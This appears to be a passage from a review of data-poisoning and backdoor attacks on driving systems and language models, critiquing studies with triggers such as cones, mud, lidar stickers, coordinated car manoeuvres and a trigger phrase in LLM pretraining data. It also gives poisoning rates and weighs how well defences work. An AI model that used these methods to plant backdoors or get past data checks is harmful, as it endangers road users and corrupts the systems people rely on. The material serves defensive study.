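In 2023, Carlini and colleagues found no sign that anyone had used split-view poisoning. Deliberately bad text has since reached public archives by another route. *Anti-AI in the Wild* (Zhang, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) studied tools that opponents of AI use to feed useless or false material to the programs that collect web pages. The study found 564 documents from these tools in Common Crawl, a public archive of the web, and one page in FineWeb, a dataset for training language models. One tool generates computer code, and 66.5% of the samples contained errors or false statements. A standard set of filters kept 93.6% of them, compared with 95.0% of genuine code,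 because it checked the code's format and not whether the code was correct. The study didn't test images.

An attacker doesn't need to own a website either. Graf, Hajishirzi and colleagues (2026), in *Pretraining Data Can Be Poisoned through Computational Propaganda*, estimated how often text posted in a public comment section would end up in training data. They found comment sections on 3.4% of sampled pages. When they inserted comments into saved copies of such pages, 71.9% survived conversion to plain text, and 5.5% of those then passed the filters. Rules about length, repetition and symbols removed the most. Multiplying the three figures gives

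$$0.034 \times 0.719 \times 0.055 \approx 0.0013,$$

so about one attempt in 750 would succeed. At that rate, an attacker would have to try roughly 190,000 pages to place 250 documents. The researchers posted nothing on live sites, where spam controls could make the task harder.

### Synthetic scenes and augmented data

A developer who generates artificial road scenes may unknowingly generate poisoned data. Lapid and Dubin (2025), in *Losing Control*, tested this with ControlNet, an add-on that makes an image generator follow a supplied outline or depth map. They paired outlines containing a small logo with an indecent image and added these pairs to the training data. When 1% of the training pairs were poisoned, the generator produced the attacker's image for 64% to 98% of outlines with the logo, depending on the model and dataset. Raising the share to 5% or 10% did not consistently increase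 the success rate, perhaps because each test used only 100 images.

The experiments used faces and everyday objects, not roads. In a driving simulator, the trigger would have to appear in the layouts that the developer supplies. The generator might then leave a pedestrian out of the image. If the developer takes the label from the layout, it would still include that pedestrian. The developer could catch this by running a separate detector on the finished image and discarding scenes that don't match their layouts.

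Developers also use generators for augmentation, adding altered or artificial versions of a dataset's examples to it. Some earlier studies of ordinary images found that augmentation weakened poisoning, possibly because new examples tend to reproduce common features and lose rare ones. In *Assessing the Operational Impact of Poisoning Attacks over Augmented 3D Point Cloud*, Lazrag, Gonzalez-Manzano and colleagues (2026) tested whether this held for point clouds, the sets of 3D points that lidar produces.

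The researchers trained a classifier to distinguish two kinds of object, using 3,000 training files and 600 test files. They poisoned files by removing half the points at random and keeping the correct label. They did this only to one class, the target class, and raised its poisoning rate in steps from 0 to 40%. In one version of the experiment, the classifier trained on these files directly. In the other, the researchers first used the files to train a generative adversarial network (GAN), in which a generator learns to produce data that a second network can't distinguish from its training data. They then used the GAN's output as the classifier's examples of the target class. The test files were clean in both versions.

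| Poisoning rate | Extra missed objects, original files (% of test files) | Extra missed objects, GAN files (% of test files) |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 1.2 | 6.4 |
| 20% | 2.8 | 12.0 |
| 40% | 5.8 | 17.6 |

The researchers call these percentages attack success rates, but the attack used no trigger. Each percentage is the number of additional target objects the classifier missed because of the poisoning, divided by the number of test files. Only 300 of the 600 test files contained target objects, so 17.6% means about 106 extra misses, or 35% of the target objects. Without the GAN, the equivalent figure is about 12%.

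In this experiment, augmentation made the poisoning more harmful. The GAN may have learned from the damaged shapes and reproduced the damage in many of its new ones. Lazrag and colleagues conclude that augmentation can increase the number of poisoned samples, but they measured the classifier's errors, not the number of defective shapes the GAN generated. They also estimate that the chance of disrupting a car's decision-making rises from 4% to 13%, based partly on probabilities they assigned by hand.

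These results are hard to apply to a car. The shapes came from ModelNet, a collection of computer-designed objects. Real lidar scans are often sparse already, so removing half their points might have a different effect. The experiment also can't show whether a GAN would preserve a backdoor, since that would depend on whether a specific trigger survived in the generated examples.

### Cars that send training updates

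In federated learning, each car trains a copy of the network on its own recordings and sends the developer only the changes to the weights. A server averages the changes from $n$ cars and adds the result to the shared network:

$$w_{\text{new}} = w_{\text{old}} + \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\Delta_i$$

Here $w$ stands for the weights and $\Delta_i$ for the change from car $i$. An attacker who controls one car can train on any data, or make up a change without training. If 1,000 cars take part, averaging reduces that car's influence to a thousandth, but the attacker can compensate by sending a much larger change. The server can prevent this by capping the size of each change, and the attacker would then need more cars or more rounds of training.

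In federated learning, the developer can't inspect the recordings because they never leave the cars. The server could reject model changes that look very different from the rest, but a car that often drives in snow might send changes that are unusual but legitimate. Some systems also hide individual changes from the server to protect drivers' privacy, which makes this check harder. This attack applies only to developers that use federated learning, and Waymo and Tesla describe collecting recordings centrally.

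### A fixed share or a fixed number?

Researchers usually report the poisoning rate, which can suggest that an attacker needs more poisoned examples as a dataset grows. Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025) tested this on language models in *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples*. They trained 72 models with 600 million to 13 billion weights, generally giving the larger ones more text. To the training text they added 100, 250 or 500 documents in which a trigger phrase came before gibberish.

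Models of every size learned to produce gibberish after the trigger when trained with 250 poisoned documents, but the attack failed with 100. The 250 documents made up 0.0035% of the training text for the smallest model but only 0.00016% for the largest. The researchers suggest that larger models offset the extra clean text by learning from fewer examples. The BadNets loss may also help explain the result, because clean documents that never contain the trigger do little to penalise the response to it, however many the developer adds.

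The number of poisoned examples also mattered more than their share of the data when Souly and colleagues fine-tuned existing models, even when they increased the clean data from 1,000 to 100,000 examples. They note that fine-tuning data often comes from outside contractors, whom an attacker might infiltrate, though researchers have done less work on how practical this is. The number needed varies between studies. In *SilentCall*, Pallakonda, Hindsbo and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned models that operate software tools. The count again mattered more than the share, but no backdoor took hold with fewer than 750 poisoned examples.

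Whether an attacker must poison a fixed share of the data or a fixed number of clips matters a great deal for a driving dataset. If a developer trains on 10 million clips, an attacker who needs 1% must poison 100,000 of them, while one who needs 250 must poison only 0.0025%. If 10,000 cars each supplied 1,000 of the clips, the first attacker would have to control the loggers of 100 cars, while the second would need only a quarter of the clips from one car. If the developer kept only one in 100 recorded clips, the second attacker would have to alter about 25,000 recordings to get 250 into training, which one car could still supply.

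A small number of poisoned clips is also easier to hide. If reviewers checked a random 1% of the 10 million clips, they would see about 1,000 of the first attacker's clips and would almost certainly notice the pattern. They would see only two or three of the second attacker's clips, which might pass for ordinary mistakes.

The evidence from vision models doesn't settle whether attackers need to poison a fixed share of the training data or a fixed number of examples. *Backdoor Directions in Vision Transformers* (2026) reports that some attacks on image classifiers succeeded only 40% to 70% of the time at a 1% poisoning rate, and that lower rates generally failed. But in two of its three datasets, 1% is 500 of 50,000 training images, so these results could mean that attackers need a fixed share, or a fixed number in the hundreds. In the LAION experiment, 1,000 images among 400 million were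 enough, but the target was a single picture.

Souly's result may not carry over to driving. The trigger phrase was the same every time, while a sticker on a road sign looks different with distance, angle and light, so a network may need more examples to recognise it. The response was also simple, and producing gibberish may be easier to learn than making a car follow a particular wrong path. Souly and colleagues say they don't know whether complex behaviour requires more poisoned examples.

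The most important difference may be how often the trigger occurs in clean data. A strange sticker might appear in no clean clips, so the network would learn how to respond to it only from the 250 poisoned clips. But if rain appeared in 5% of the 10 million clips, 500,000 clips would show correct driving in the rain, and the 250 poisoned clips would make up only 0.05% of the rainy examples. An attacker who used rain as a trigger would probably need many more poisoned clips as the clean dataset grew.

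The number of poisoned examples also depends on what counts as one example. A 20-second clip recorded at ten frames a second contains 200 images, so 250 poisoned clips could give a perception network 50,000 poisoned images. A planning network that treats each clip as one manoeuvre would get only 250 poisoned examples.

Further training may weaken the poison too. Souly and colleagues found that additional clean training gradually reduced the success of one of their backdoors, but they did not test whether any would survive a full course of safety training. Graf and colleagues saw a larger drop in models they had poisoned to favour one brand over another. In their biggest model, the poison initially increased the preference by 19 percentage points, but by less than 3 after fine-tuning on clean data. A driving network trained first on poisoned web data and then on millions of clean clips might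 lose much of the effect in the same way. Poison in the developer's own driving data would enter later, with less clean training after it.

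## What can poisoned data make a perception model do?

The BadNets sign classifier had three possible labels, so an attacker could only swap one for another. Most perception networks in a car produce more detailed output. A lane detector draws the lane boundaries as curves, and a 3D object detector places a box around each road user. Poisoned data can teach these networks to move a boundary sideways, shrink the box around a car, leave the car out, or report an object that isn't there.

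### False lanes and false boxes

A lane detector describes each boundary in a camera image as a series of points $p_1, \dots, p_m$. An attacker who wants the car to drive too far to one side can move every point in the label by the same number of pixels, $\beta$:

$$p'_j = p_j + (\beta, 0)$$

Training on these altered examples alongside clean ones installs the backdoor, as in BadNets. The attacker can also straighten a bend, rotate the boundaries so that the lane seems to lead into the next one, or delete the points so that the network detects no lanes.

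In a 3D detector, each box has a position, size, direction and class, and an attacker can change any of these in the training labels. Deleting a box teaches the network to ignore the car inside it, and adding one would teach it to report an obstacle on an empty road. Kim and Kaur (2024) warn in *A Survey on Adversarial Robustness of LiDAR-based Machine Learning Perception in Autonomous Vehicles* that a false object could cause emergency braking. The experiments below tested shifted, rotated, shrunken and missing outputs, but not invented objects.

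These outputs also make an attack harder to score. A sign classifier either gives the attacker's label or doesn't, but a predicted lane can move only part of the way to where the attacker wants it. Researchers have defined success in several ways, and some of these definitions make a failed attack look half successful.

### Traffic cones and mud on the road

In *Physical Backdoor Attacks to Lane Detection Systems in Autonomous Driving*, Han, Xu and colleagues (2022) presented what they describe as the first physical backdoor attack on lane detection. They used TuSimple, a public dataset with 3,626 labelled training images, mostly of highways. Their trigger was two traffic cones in an arrangement they had not found in common driving datasets. They inserted the cones into 20 to 100 training images, changed the direction of the labelled lane, and trained four types of lane detector.

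With the cones in view, the lanes found by the backdoored detectors implied a direction of travel that was wrong by 16° to 26° on average, compared with 3° or less for clean detectors. Twenty poisoned images, or 0.55% of the training set, worked almost as well as 100. One detector's error was 24.6° with 20 images and 25.4° with 100. This suggests that a few examples can be enough, although the researchers did not test whether a larger dataset would require more.

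Han and colleagues also claim a success rate of about 96% but give no results to support it. In an appendix, they report very low rates on a conventional measure. They argue that this measure is misleading because it counts every lane boundary in the image, while their attack changes only the lane the car is in.

The researchers then tried the attack on a Baidu Apollo development car and a small unmanned ground vehicle. In one closed-loop test, the ground vehicle mistook a right turn for a left turn and drove into trees beside the road. The researchers don't report how many drives they made or how often the attack failed.

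The cones worked best when they looked much as they had in training. In *Towards Robust Physical-world Backdoor Attacks on Lane Detection*, Zhang, Liu and colleagues (2024) repeated the attack, this time aiming to shift the lanes sideways by 60 pixels. On one detector, the attack scored 94% with the cones in their original position, 55% when the researchers moved them and 51% in simulated sunlight.

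Zhang and colleagues used irregular brown patches that resembled mud as the trigger instead of cones, and varied the patches' position and the simulated weather during training. They tested four detectors under changes in the trigger's position, shape, size and viewpoint, and in the weather and light. With 10% of the images poisoned, the attack's average success rate was 83% to 95%, depending on the detector. With 1% poisoned, it was 67% to 88%.

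The score on this test is the share of lane points that fall within 20 pixels of the attacker's false lane, and a score of 50% probably means that the attack failed. With a white square as the trigger, one detector scored about 53% in every condition, including the one it had been trained on. Many other triggers fell to about the same level when conditions changed. A detector that ignores the trigger therefore seems to get about half the points anyway, though the researchers don't report a clean detector's score. The results are clearer when the goal is to make the lanes disappear. On the same detector, the white square then scored 9% and the mud 93%.

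Zhang and colleagues also ran the best-controlled driving test of these attacks, with 20 runs in each condition. A small robot followed lanes on an indoor track at 1 km/h. It left its lane in 90% to 95% of runs with mud stickers on the track, 75% to 85% with dirt on the lens, and 5% to 10% with neither. The test shows that false lanes can steer a vehicle, but a robot this slow is very different from a car with maps and other sensors.

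The detectors also responded to pictures of mud that were not in their training data. This makes the attack easier to trigger, but ordinary mud could also set it off without the attacker's involvement. The developer might then notice the fault during road tests.

### DBALD and natural-looking triggers

Cones and brown pixels pasted into a training image can look out of place. *Towards Stealthy and Effective Backdoor Attacks on Lane Detection* (Liao, Cao and colleagues, 2025) presents DBALD, a method for making these triggers less noticeable. It uses a diffusion model, a type of image generator, to paint a small patch of mud or a traffic cone into the road scene while preserving the lane markings and traffic around it. DBALD places the trigger where a lane detector similar to the target is most sensitive to changes in the image, so the attacker needs the training data and must know which type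 of detector the developer will use.

The researchers tested four detectors on TuSimple and on CULane, a larger dataset of more complex urban scenes. They poisoned 10% of the training images. The attacks aimed to make the detectors shift or miss lanes on both datasets, and to rotate lanes on CULane only. The results below are for mud triggers, averaged over the attacks tested on each dataset.

| Detector | CULane success (%) | CULane clean accuracy, before → after (%) | TuSimple success (%) | TuSimple clean accuracy, before → after (%) |
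|---|---|---|---|---|
| LaneATT | 76.4 | 75.0 → 74.2 | 90.8 | 96.8 → 95.7 |
| ADNet | 66.5 | 85.5 → 82.4 | 80.7 | 96.9 → 96.6 |
| SCNN | 70.7 | 69.8 → 68.8 | 93.5 | 93.8 → 92.3 |
| RESA | 73.4 | 79.0 → 77.4 | 95.4 | 96.8 → 96.7 |

Most detectors lost less than two points of clean accuracy, which a developer could easily mistake for normal variation between training runs. DBALD's advantage over earlier attacks varied widely. On LaneATT, it beat the earlier mud attack by 22 points on CULane but by only about one point on TuSimple. On SCNN with CULane, a plain white square scored 67%, only four points below DBALD. Choosing the position carefully added 1 to 7 points in the tests that measured it.

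The lane-shifting attack succeeded 64% of the time on LaneATT and 68% on RESA when 1% of the CULane images were poisoned, and 74% and 77% when 10% were. Liao and colleagues say that 1% was 177 images, which implies about 17,700 training images in total. CULane has about 88,000, so they may have used only some of them.

The attack succeeded much more often when the trigger was larger in the image. On LaneATT, the success rate was 74% when the mud covered an area 40 pixels square and 32% when it covered 10 pixels square. An approaching car might therefore detect the lanes correctly at first and detect them incorrectly only when it was close to the mud.

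For the physical tests, the researchers photographed real cones at four closed-road sites by day and night, and ran the 100 images through a backdoored LaneATT. The attack succeeded 57% of the time. Adding rain, blur or obstructions with software lowered the rate to between 45% and 49%. In a separate test on 50 images of real mud, the rate was 62%. The researchers don't report how a clean detector scored on these photographs. If they used the same scoring as in the digital tests, a detector could get much of the 57% without responding to the trigger. The tests were also not closed-loop, because the detector did not steer a car.

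### Defences tried on lane detectors

Neural Cleanse and STRIP, two well-known methods for finding backdoors, rely on the network's class labels. Neural Cleanse, for instance, searches for a possible trigger for each class. Lane detectors don't sort images into classes, so Han and colleagues did not test either method.

They instead tried fine-pruning, which removes neurons that are mostly inactive on clean images and then retrains the network. Removing the backdoor would have raised the detector's accuracy on images with the cones. But after they removed 400 of the 1,024 neurons in one layer, that accuracy fell from 70% to 63%, and accuracy on clean images fell from 94% to 78%.

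Liao and colleagues had similar results with DBALD. Removing 400 of 512 neurons cut the attack's success rate from 74% to 16%, but clean accuracy fell from 74% to 21%, which made the detector useless. Further training on clean images did less harm but reduced the success rate only to 64%.

In tests, software detected few of DBALD's poisoned images. Of three detectors designed to recognise artificial images, the best flagged 2.7% of DBALD's CULane images, compared with 59% for the earlier mud attack. A vision-language model asked to look for anything unusual flagged 6 of 100 images with cones and 3 of 100 with mud. DBALD changes only a small part of a real photograph, so detectors built to recognise entirely artificial images have little to detect. None of these tests checked the images' lane labels, which were wrong.

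### Why lidar triggers failed outdoors

A lidar point has a position and usually an intensity, which is the strength of the reflected light. An attacker poisons lidar data digitally by adding points that imitate a trigger object. The backdoor will work on the road only if the real object produces similar points.

Earlier attacks often failed this test because they didn't account for the trigger's material. Polished metal reflects strongly when the laser hits it head-on but sends most of the light elsewhere at an angle. A faraway object also returns fewer points. A network could therefore learn to respond to a pattern that the real object rarely produced. Some attackers avoided this problem by using large objects, such as a ball on a car's roof, but people would easily notice them.

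In *MOBA*, presented at the AAAI conference in 2026, Chaturvedi, Bagwe and colleagues calculated how a matt surface reflects laser light, averaged over many angles. They used the result to set the intensity of the added points, and added fewer points at greater distances. The physical trigger was a small coated plate that looked like a common car sticker. The attacker would poison a public dataset and wait for a developer to use it.

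The researchers poisoned 15% of the 3,712 training samples in KITTI, a public driving dataset, and trained their detectors on it. They then recorded about 500 pairs of camera images and lidar scans outdoors, with the trigger on a real vehicle. Their headline success rate of 93.5% matches the average for shrinking the vehicle's box on four detectors. The attack succeeded 90% to 94% of the time on the three detectors that used only lidar, and 96% of the time on MVX-Net, which also used a camera.

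It is unclear what those percentages measure. Chaturvedi and colleagues define success in this attack as the proportion by which the box shrinks, but the figures look more like the share of cases in which the attack succeeded. In an extended version of the paper, Chaturvedi, Bagwe and colleagues (2025) give success rates of 91.67%, 88.88% and 96.42% for three viewing angles. These match 11 of 12, 8 of 9 and 27 of 28 cases. Together that makes 46 of 49, or 93.87%, which is exactly the overall rate for one of the detectors. The headline result may therefore rest on about 50 cases per detector, and may not show how much each box shrank.

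The attack made the vehicle disappear 95% of the time on one lidar detector but only 58% of the time on MVX-Net, which combines lidar and camera data. The camera image had no trigger and still showed the vehicle, which may have helped MVX-Net detect it. But the camera did not stop the attack from shrinking the vehicle's bounding box, so a second sensor is not a reliable defence if the network that combines the two sensors is trained on the same poisoned labels.

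The earlier attacks succeeded 34% to 50% of the time on the three lidar detectors, and one designed for combined sensors succeeded 63% of the time on MVX-Net. Chaturvedi and colleagues rebuilt these attacks with their own sticker-shaped trigger, so the comparison doesn't show how well the original objects would have worked. Modelling the material helped more on some detectors than on others. Leaving out the angle calculation reduced success by 37 points on two detectors but by about 10 on a third. On MVX-Net, random intensities did almost as well as calculated ones (92% against 96%), a difference of two cases if each test had 49.

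The real material mattered more. On MVX-Net, a plain aluminium trigger scored 37%, and paper versions that looked like stickers scored 46% to 51%. An ordinary paper sticker might therefore set off the backdoor by accident. Alternatively, the poisoned detector may often shrink boxes without any trigger, but the researchers don't report that baseline.

The attack also needed a lot of poisoned data. When 5% of the data was poisoned, its success rate fell to 70% on one lidar detector and 65% on MVX-Net. Even 5% is far more than one car could contribute to a large fleet's data, although someone who republished a small public dataset could poison that much of it.

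The physical tests covered three viewing angles and three distances (close, medium and far, with no figures in metres). The researchers recorded in varied conditions but don't give separate results for rain, fog or dust. The detectors analysed recordings, so no car braked or steered in response. The researchers did not test any defences.

### What would a label check catch?

Dirty-label poisoning gives the altered example a wrong label. The two mud attacks, MOBA, and the main version of Han's attack all work this way. Even if the trigger looks natural, a person who displays the label over the image can see that the labeled lane runs beside the painted line, or that the box is much smaller than the car. A program could also reject boxes too small to hold a real car. A missing box is harder to judge because it may look like an ordinary oversight.

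The reviewer has to open a poisoned example first. If a share $r$ of the examples is poisoned and the reviewer checks $k$ at random, the chance of seeing at least one is

$$P = 1 - (1 - r)^k.$$

The mud attacks poison 10% of the images, so a random check of 50 images has a 99.5% chance of including at least one poisoned image. Han's attack poisons only 20 of 3,626 images, which lowers the chance to 24%.

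Han and colleagues also made a clean-label version of their attack, which exploits how lane detectors shrink images before using them. At full size, each image they altered showed an ordinary bend with a correct label and no cones. When the training software shrank the image, it showed a bend in the opposite direction with the cones beside it. The detectors trained on these images were wrong by 21° to 35° when the cones were present.

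A reviewer would see this attack only in the shrunken images, where the label no longer matches the road. Han and colleagues note that labelling firms normally inspect the full-size originals, so the developer would have to add a check of the shrunken images to its training pipeline.

Label checks can't expose a poisoned example whose label is correct at every size. Attackers have poisoned classifiers with such examples by subtly altering the images, but Han and colleagues argue that those methods depend on classes and don't carry over to lane detection. *Mirage* (2026) proposes a clean-label backdoor for lidar object detectors. A developer would have to look for unusual objects or patterns in the data, or test the finished network, to catch such an attack.

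The success rates in the table below use different measures, so a higher figure doesn't necessarily mean a more dangerous attack.

| Attack and target | Trigger type | Poisoning rate | Success | Loss of clean accuracy | Kind of test |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Han and colleagues, dirty-label: lane direction | Traffic cones | 0.6–2.8% | 16–26° error | Up to 2.0 points on three detectors | Digital and physical |
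| Han and colleagues, clean-label: lane direction | Traffic cones | About 2.8% | 21–35° error | Up to 0.6 points | Digital, physical and closed-loop (number of drives not given) |
| Zhang and colleagues: lane position | Mud | 10% | 83–95% of lane points | 0.2–2.1 points | Digital |
| Zhang and colleagues: lane position | Mud stickers or dirty lens | 10% | Robot left lane in 75–95% of runs | Not measured on the track | Physical and closed-loop (indoor robot) |
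| Liao and colleagues, DBALD: lanes, TuSimple | Generated mud | 10% | 81–95% | 0.1–1.5 points | Digital |
| Liao and colleagues, DBALD: lanes, CULane | Generated mud | 10% | 67–76% | 0.8–3.1 points | Digital |
| Liao and colleagues, DBALD: lane position | Real cones or mud | 10% | 57% (cones), 62% (mud) | Not measured on these images | Physical (recorded images) |
| Chaturvedi and colleagues, MOBA: smaller box | Coated plate disguised as a sticker | 15% | 90–96% | Not given; average precision about 90% after poisoning | Physical (recorded scans) |
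| Chaturvedi and colleagues, MOBA: missing box | Coated plate disguised as a sticker | 15% | 95% (lidar), 58% (lidar and camera) | Not given | Physical (recorded scans) |

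## What can poisoned data make prediction, planning and control do?

A person can find the cones, mud and stickers used against lane and object detectors by opening the right image. But prediction, planning and control depend on how a scene changes over several seconds, so an attacker can use a pattern of movement as the trigger. For example, the trigger could be a car that drifts left, straightens up and then slows down. Each frame of the recording would show an ordinary car on an ordinary road, so a reviewer checking images one at a time would not find the trigger. The reviewer would have to compare the car's position across many frames and know which pattern to look for.

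A manoeuvre also leaves nothing on the road to find later. But the attacker has to be there to drive it, whereas a sticker works unattended.

### False forecasts of another car's path

Trajectory predictors are networks that use each road user's recent positions, and usually a map of the lanes, to forecast where it will go. If a predictor wrongly forecasts that a neighbouring car will turn into the self-driving vehicle's path, the vehicle may brake or swerve unnecessarily.

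Pourkeshavarz, Sabokrou and Rasouli (2023), in *Adversarial Backdoor Attack by Naturalistic Data Poisoning on Trajectory Prediction*, presented what they believed was the first backdoor attack on a trajectory-prediction network. The trigger was the recent path of the nearest vehicle, with small deviations that a real car could drive. The network might then falsely predict that this vehicle was about to turn towards the self-driving car.

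The researchers installed this backdoor by bending the lanes in selected training examples and moving the cars' paths to match, so that each example seemed to show cars following a curved road. They chose bends that would change the network's weights in nearly the same direction as training on the trigger path paired with a false future. Adding that pair to the training data is the more obvious method, but the false future might cross lane lines or leave the road. Because the poisoned examples don't directly show the trigger path, searching the dataset for strange manoeuvres would not find it. A developer with its own map of the area could check whether the lanes in each example match the real road, although the researchers didn't test this.

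An attack counted as successful if the backdoored network's error on a triggered path exceeded a clean network's error on the same path by more than 1 metre. A car 1.7 metres wide can stray about 1 metre from the centre of a 3.7-metre lane before leaving it. Comparing the two networks removes error that an unusual path would cause anyway. But any increase in error above 1 metre counts, even if the forecast looks nothing like the attacker's false future.

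With 5% of the training examples poisoned, the attack succeeded 74% to 91% of the time on six networks, judged by average error along the path. The researchers designed the poisoned examples using a different network from the victim's, so the attacker needed the training data but not the victim's network.

The backdoor stayed hidden less consistently than the paper's summary suggests. In one test of a network called HiVT, the average error on ordinary paths rose only from 0.66 to 0.75 metres, while the error on the set with triggers was 3.67 metres. On another network, MMTransformer, the error on ordinary paths roughly doubled in every version of the attack, from 0.70 metres to between 1.39 and 1.56. A developer who compared that network with an earlier clean version would probably notice the increase.

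Five per cent was also the lowest poisoning rate the study tested. In Argoverse, one of its two public datasets, that is about 10,000 driving sequences. The tests covered only the forecast, so they don't show how a planner would have reacted to it.

### Overtaking cars that make the vehicle turn

An attack on an end-to-end driving agent can produce the dangerous action directly. Chen, Feng and colleagues (2025) used the movements of two other cars to make an agent suddenly turn left or brake (*Temporal Logic-Based Multi-Vehicle Backdoor Attacks against Offline RL Agents*).

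Demontis, Pintor and colleagues (2022) explain in *A Survey on Reinforcement Learning Security with Application to Autonomous Driving* that an agent trained by reinforcement learning becomes more likely to repeat actions that earn a reward. In offline reinforcement learning, the agent learns only from recorded driving and can't try actions for itself. An attacker who can edit the recordings can therefore replace a safe action with a dangerous one and give the dangerous one a high reward.

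The simplest of the three triggers was two cars passing the victim at the same time. Chen and colleagues defined each trigger in temporal logic, a notation for stating when something must be true. $\mathbf{F}_{[a,b]}\,p$ means that $p$ is true at some moment between times $a$ and $b$, and $\mathbf{G}_{[a,b]}\,p$ means that it is true throughout. A coordinated pass by two cars can then be written as

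$$\Phi = \mathbf{F}_{[a_1,b_1]}(\text{car 1 is in region } R_1)\;\wedge\;\mathbf{F}_{[a_2,b_2]}(\text{car 2 is in region } R_2).$$

Each car must reach its region during its time window, and $\wedge$ means both conditions must hold. Software turns the formula into a score, which is positive if the cars' paths satisfy it and negative if they don't. The researchers let simulated drivers follow ordinary rules for keeping a lane and overtaking, then varied the starting positions and speeds until the score was positive. This produced a trigger made of plausible driving, without anyone having to draw the paths by hand.

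At first, the backdoor activated too easily. An agent trained to turn left when two cars passed also turned left when only one passed, because the two situations looked similar. The researchers corrected this by adding near misses, which they called patch trajectories, to the training data, using as many as there were poisoned recordings. In each near miss, the traffic resembled the trigger but had a clearly negative score, and the agent drove correctly.

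Without the near misses, similar traffic made the agent fail in 78% to 100% of test drives, but with them it failed in 13% or fewer. A tester driving the poisoned agent through ordinary traffic would therefore be much less likely to set off the backdoor by accident.

The closed-loop tests used MetaDrive, a driving simulator. The table shows how often an agent failed to reach its destination safely when 10% of the training data was poisoned and the attacker wanted a left turn. It combines medium and hard routes because the paper's tables are inconsistent about which results belong to which.

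| Agent and traffic | Failed drives, easy routes (%) | Failed drives, medium and hard routes (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Clean agent, no trigger | 0 | 18–23 |
| Backdoored agent, no trigger | 0 | 15–34 |
| Backdoored agent, two cars pass together | 100 | 100 |
| Backdoored agent, one car passes and another overtakes | 100 | 89–100 |
| Backdoored agent, one car brakes and another overtakes | 90 | 56–73 |

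The clean agent in this comparison did not face the attackers' cars, and two cars driving close by might make any agent fail more often. Very similar traffic rarely caused a failure in the tests with near misses, which partly addresses this objection.

The training method mattered too. Agents that simply imitated the recorded actions failed in 90% of drives with the trigger on easy routes. On hard routes, they failed in 31% of drives with the trigger and 35% without it, so the backdoor had no measurable effect there. These agents also drove badly without poisoning, so this result may not mean that imitation is safer.

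Two assumptions make the attack look easier than it would be against a real car. The first is that the agent doesn't have to detect the cars in camera images, because MetaDrive gave it a list of measurements, such as its own speed and the distances to nearby objects. The second is that a dishonest labelling firm could change the recorded actions and rewards. But steering and braking records come from the car, so an insider or someone who broke into a data logger would be better placed to make those changes.

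Chen and colleagues tried two defences against the simultaneous pass. The first, smoothing, removes small irregularities from the recorded paths before training. It reduced failures from 100% to between 21% and 31% when the attacker wanted the agent to brake, but every drive still failed when the attacker wanted a left turn. The second limits how far unusual examples can change the weights and adds random noise, but it did not prevent failures with either action.

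Pourkeshavarz and colleagues had tried a similar limit on their trajectory predictors, and it lowered the attack's success rate by only 3 to 5 percentage points. Both teams suggest a similar explanation, that the poisoned examples resemble normal driving and don't change the weights in an unusual way.

### The rider who vanishes from the forecast

A planner trained only on clean data can also inherit a backdoor from a world model, a network that predicts how the scene around the car will develop. In some designs, the world model predicts the next few video frames, and the planner uses the model's internal description of that future to choose a path.

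In *BadDreamer*, Shuai, Xie and Zeng (2026) attacked an open-source system of this kind. They divided driving videos into windows of eight frames, and the world model learns to predict the last four frames of each window from the first four. In the poisoned windows, they added an oncoming delivery rider with a yellow helmet to the first four frames and left the last four unchanged, so the rider disappeared after the fourth frame. A model trained on these windows learns to predict that riders with yellow helmets will disappear.

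The researchers then froze the world model and trained the planner on genuine recordings with correct paths. This training could not correct the frozen world model. When a rider in a yellow helmet approached, the world model's output showed an empty road, and the planner had learned to keep driving when the road was empty.

The poisoning rate was 5%, which would be about 1,400 of the 28,130 training windows, but an appendix lists 1,707 poisoned windows for each pass through the data, or about 6%. The results below are for test clips in which the rider appeared in all four frames given to the model.

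| Result | Clean world model (%) | 2.5% poisoned (%) | 5% poisoned (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| No rider in any of the four predicted frames | 18.8 | 86.2 | 92.5 |
| Planner continues when it should slow down, yield or stop | 17.5 | 83.8 | 90.3 |
| Both in the same clip | 12.5 | 70.0 | 86.2 |

The bottom row best measures the whole attack because it requires both that the world model loses the rider and that the planner continues.

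The clean model's mistakes help show that losing the rider in the forecast leads the planner to continue. The clean model lost the rider in 18.8% of clips, and the planner continued in about two-thirds of those. When the model kept the rider, the planner continued in only about 6% of clips. The planner therefore seems to depend heavily on the world model's forecast, which is a safety problem even without an attacker.

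These percentages probably come from a small test. Eight of the nine each match a whole number of clips out of 80, while the appendix lists only 28 validation windows for the attack at 5% poisoning.

The poisoned models' predicted frames and planned paths scored slightly better than the clean model's on ordinary clips, so average scores would not have exposed the backdoor. Testing with other riders might have exposed it, because a rider in blue produced the full failure in 24.6% of clips and a yellow bicycle in 31.4%, compared with 12.5% for the clean system with the yellow-helmeted rider. The training data contained only clean and poisoned windows, without near misses like Chen's to make the trigger more precise. Real delivery riders in yellow helmets could also set off the backdoor, as ordinary mud could in the lane-detection attack.

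A developer might catch the poisoned windows before training by comparing the video with lidar, or by tracking objects from frame to frame, since a rider shouldn't disappear while still in view, but Shuai and colleagues didn't test any defences.

They also didn't let the planner control the car. In a closed-loop test, the cameras would keep recording the approaching rider and the world model would make a new forecast each time. The car might correct its path, or the world model might leave the rider out of each forecast again.

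### Graffiti and a change of language

Some driving systems use a vision-language model to answer questions about a scene, such as whether a pedestrian is likely to cross. An attacker can put part of the trigger in the picture and part in the question. In *Multimodal Backdoor Attack on VLMs for Autonomous Driving*, Wang, Liang and colleagues (2026) combined graffiti on a wall with a question in Chinese instead of English. They used an image generator to add the graffiti to street scenes from a public driving dataset. When both parts were present, the backdoored model was meant to include the attacker's chosen text in its answer.

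The abstract gives a 90% success rate for a 10% poisoning rate, but the results section shows that the attack succeeded every time at 10% on both sizes of the model. The 90% is the larger model's average over poisoning rates of 2.5%, 5% and 10%, and at 2.5% the attack succeeded 75% of the time. Every success rate for a single setting is a multiple of 5%, so the researchers may have tested only 20 triggered questions per setting.

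The language did most of the work:

| Trigger | Average success, smaller model (%) | Average success, larger model (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Graffiti only | 30.0 | 11.7 |
| Chinese question only | 85.0 | 95.0 |
| Both | 86.7 | 90.0 |

An attacker at the roadside could supply only the graffiti part of this trigger, and graffiti rarely worked alone. In many cars, the developer's software would write the questions, always in the same language, so the attacker would also need to change the software or persuade a passenger to ask in Chinese. The experiment is stronger evidence that text can trigger a backdoor in a driving model than that graffiti could control a car. Asking the model the same questions in several languages would be an easy way to look for this backdoor.

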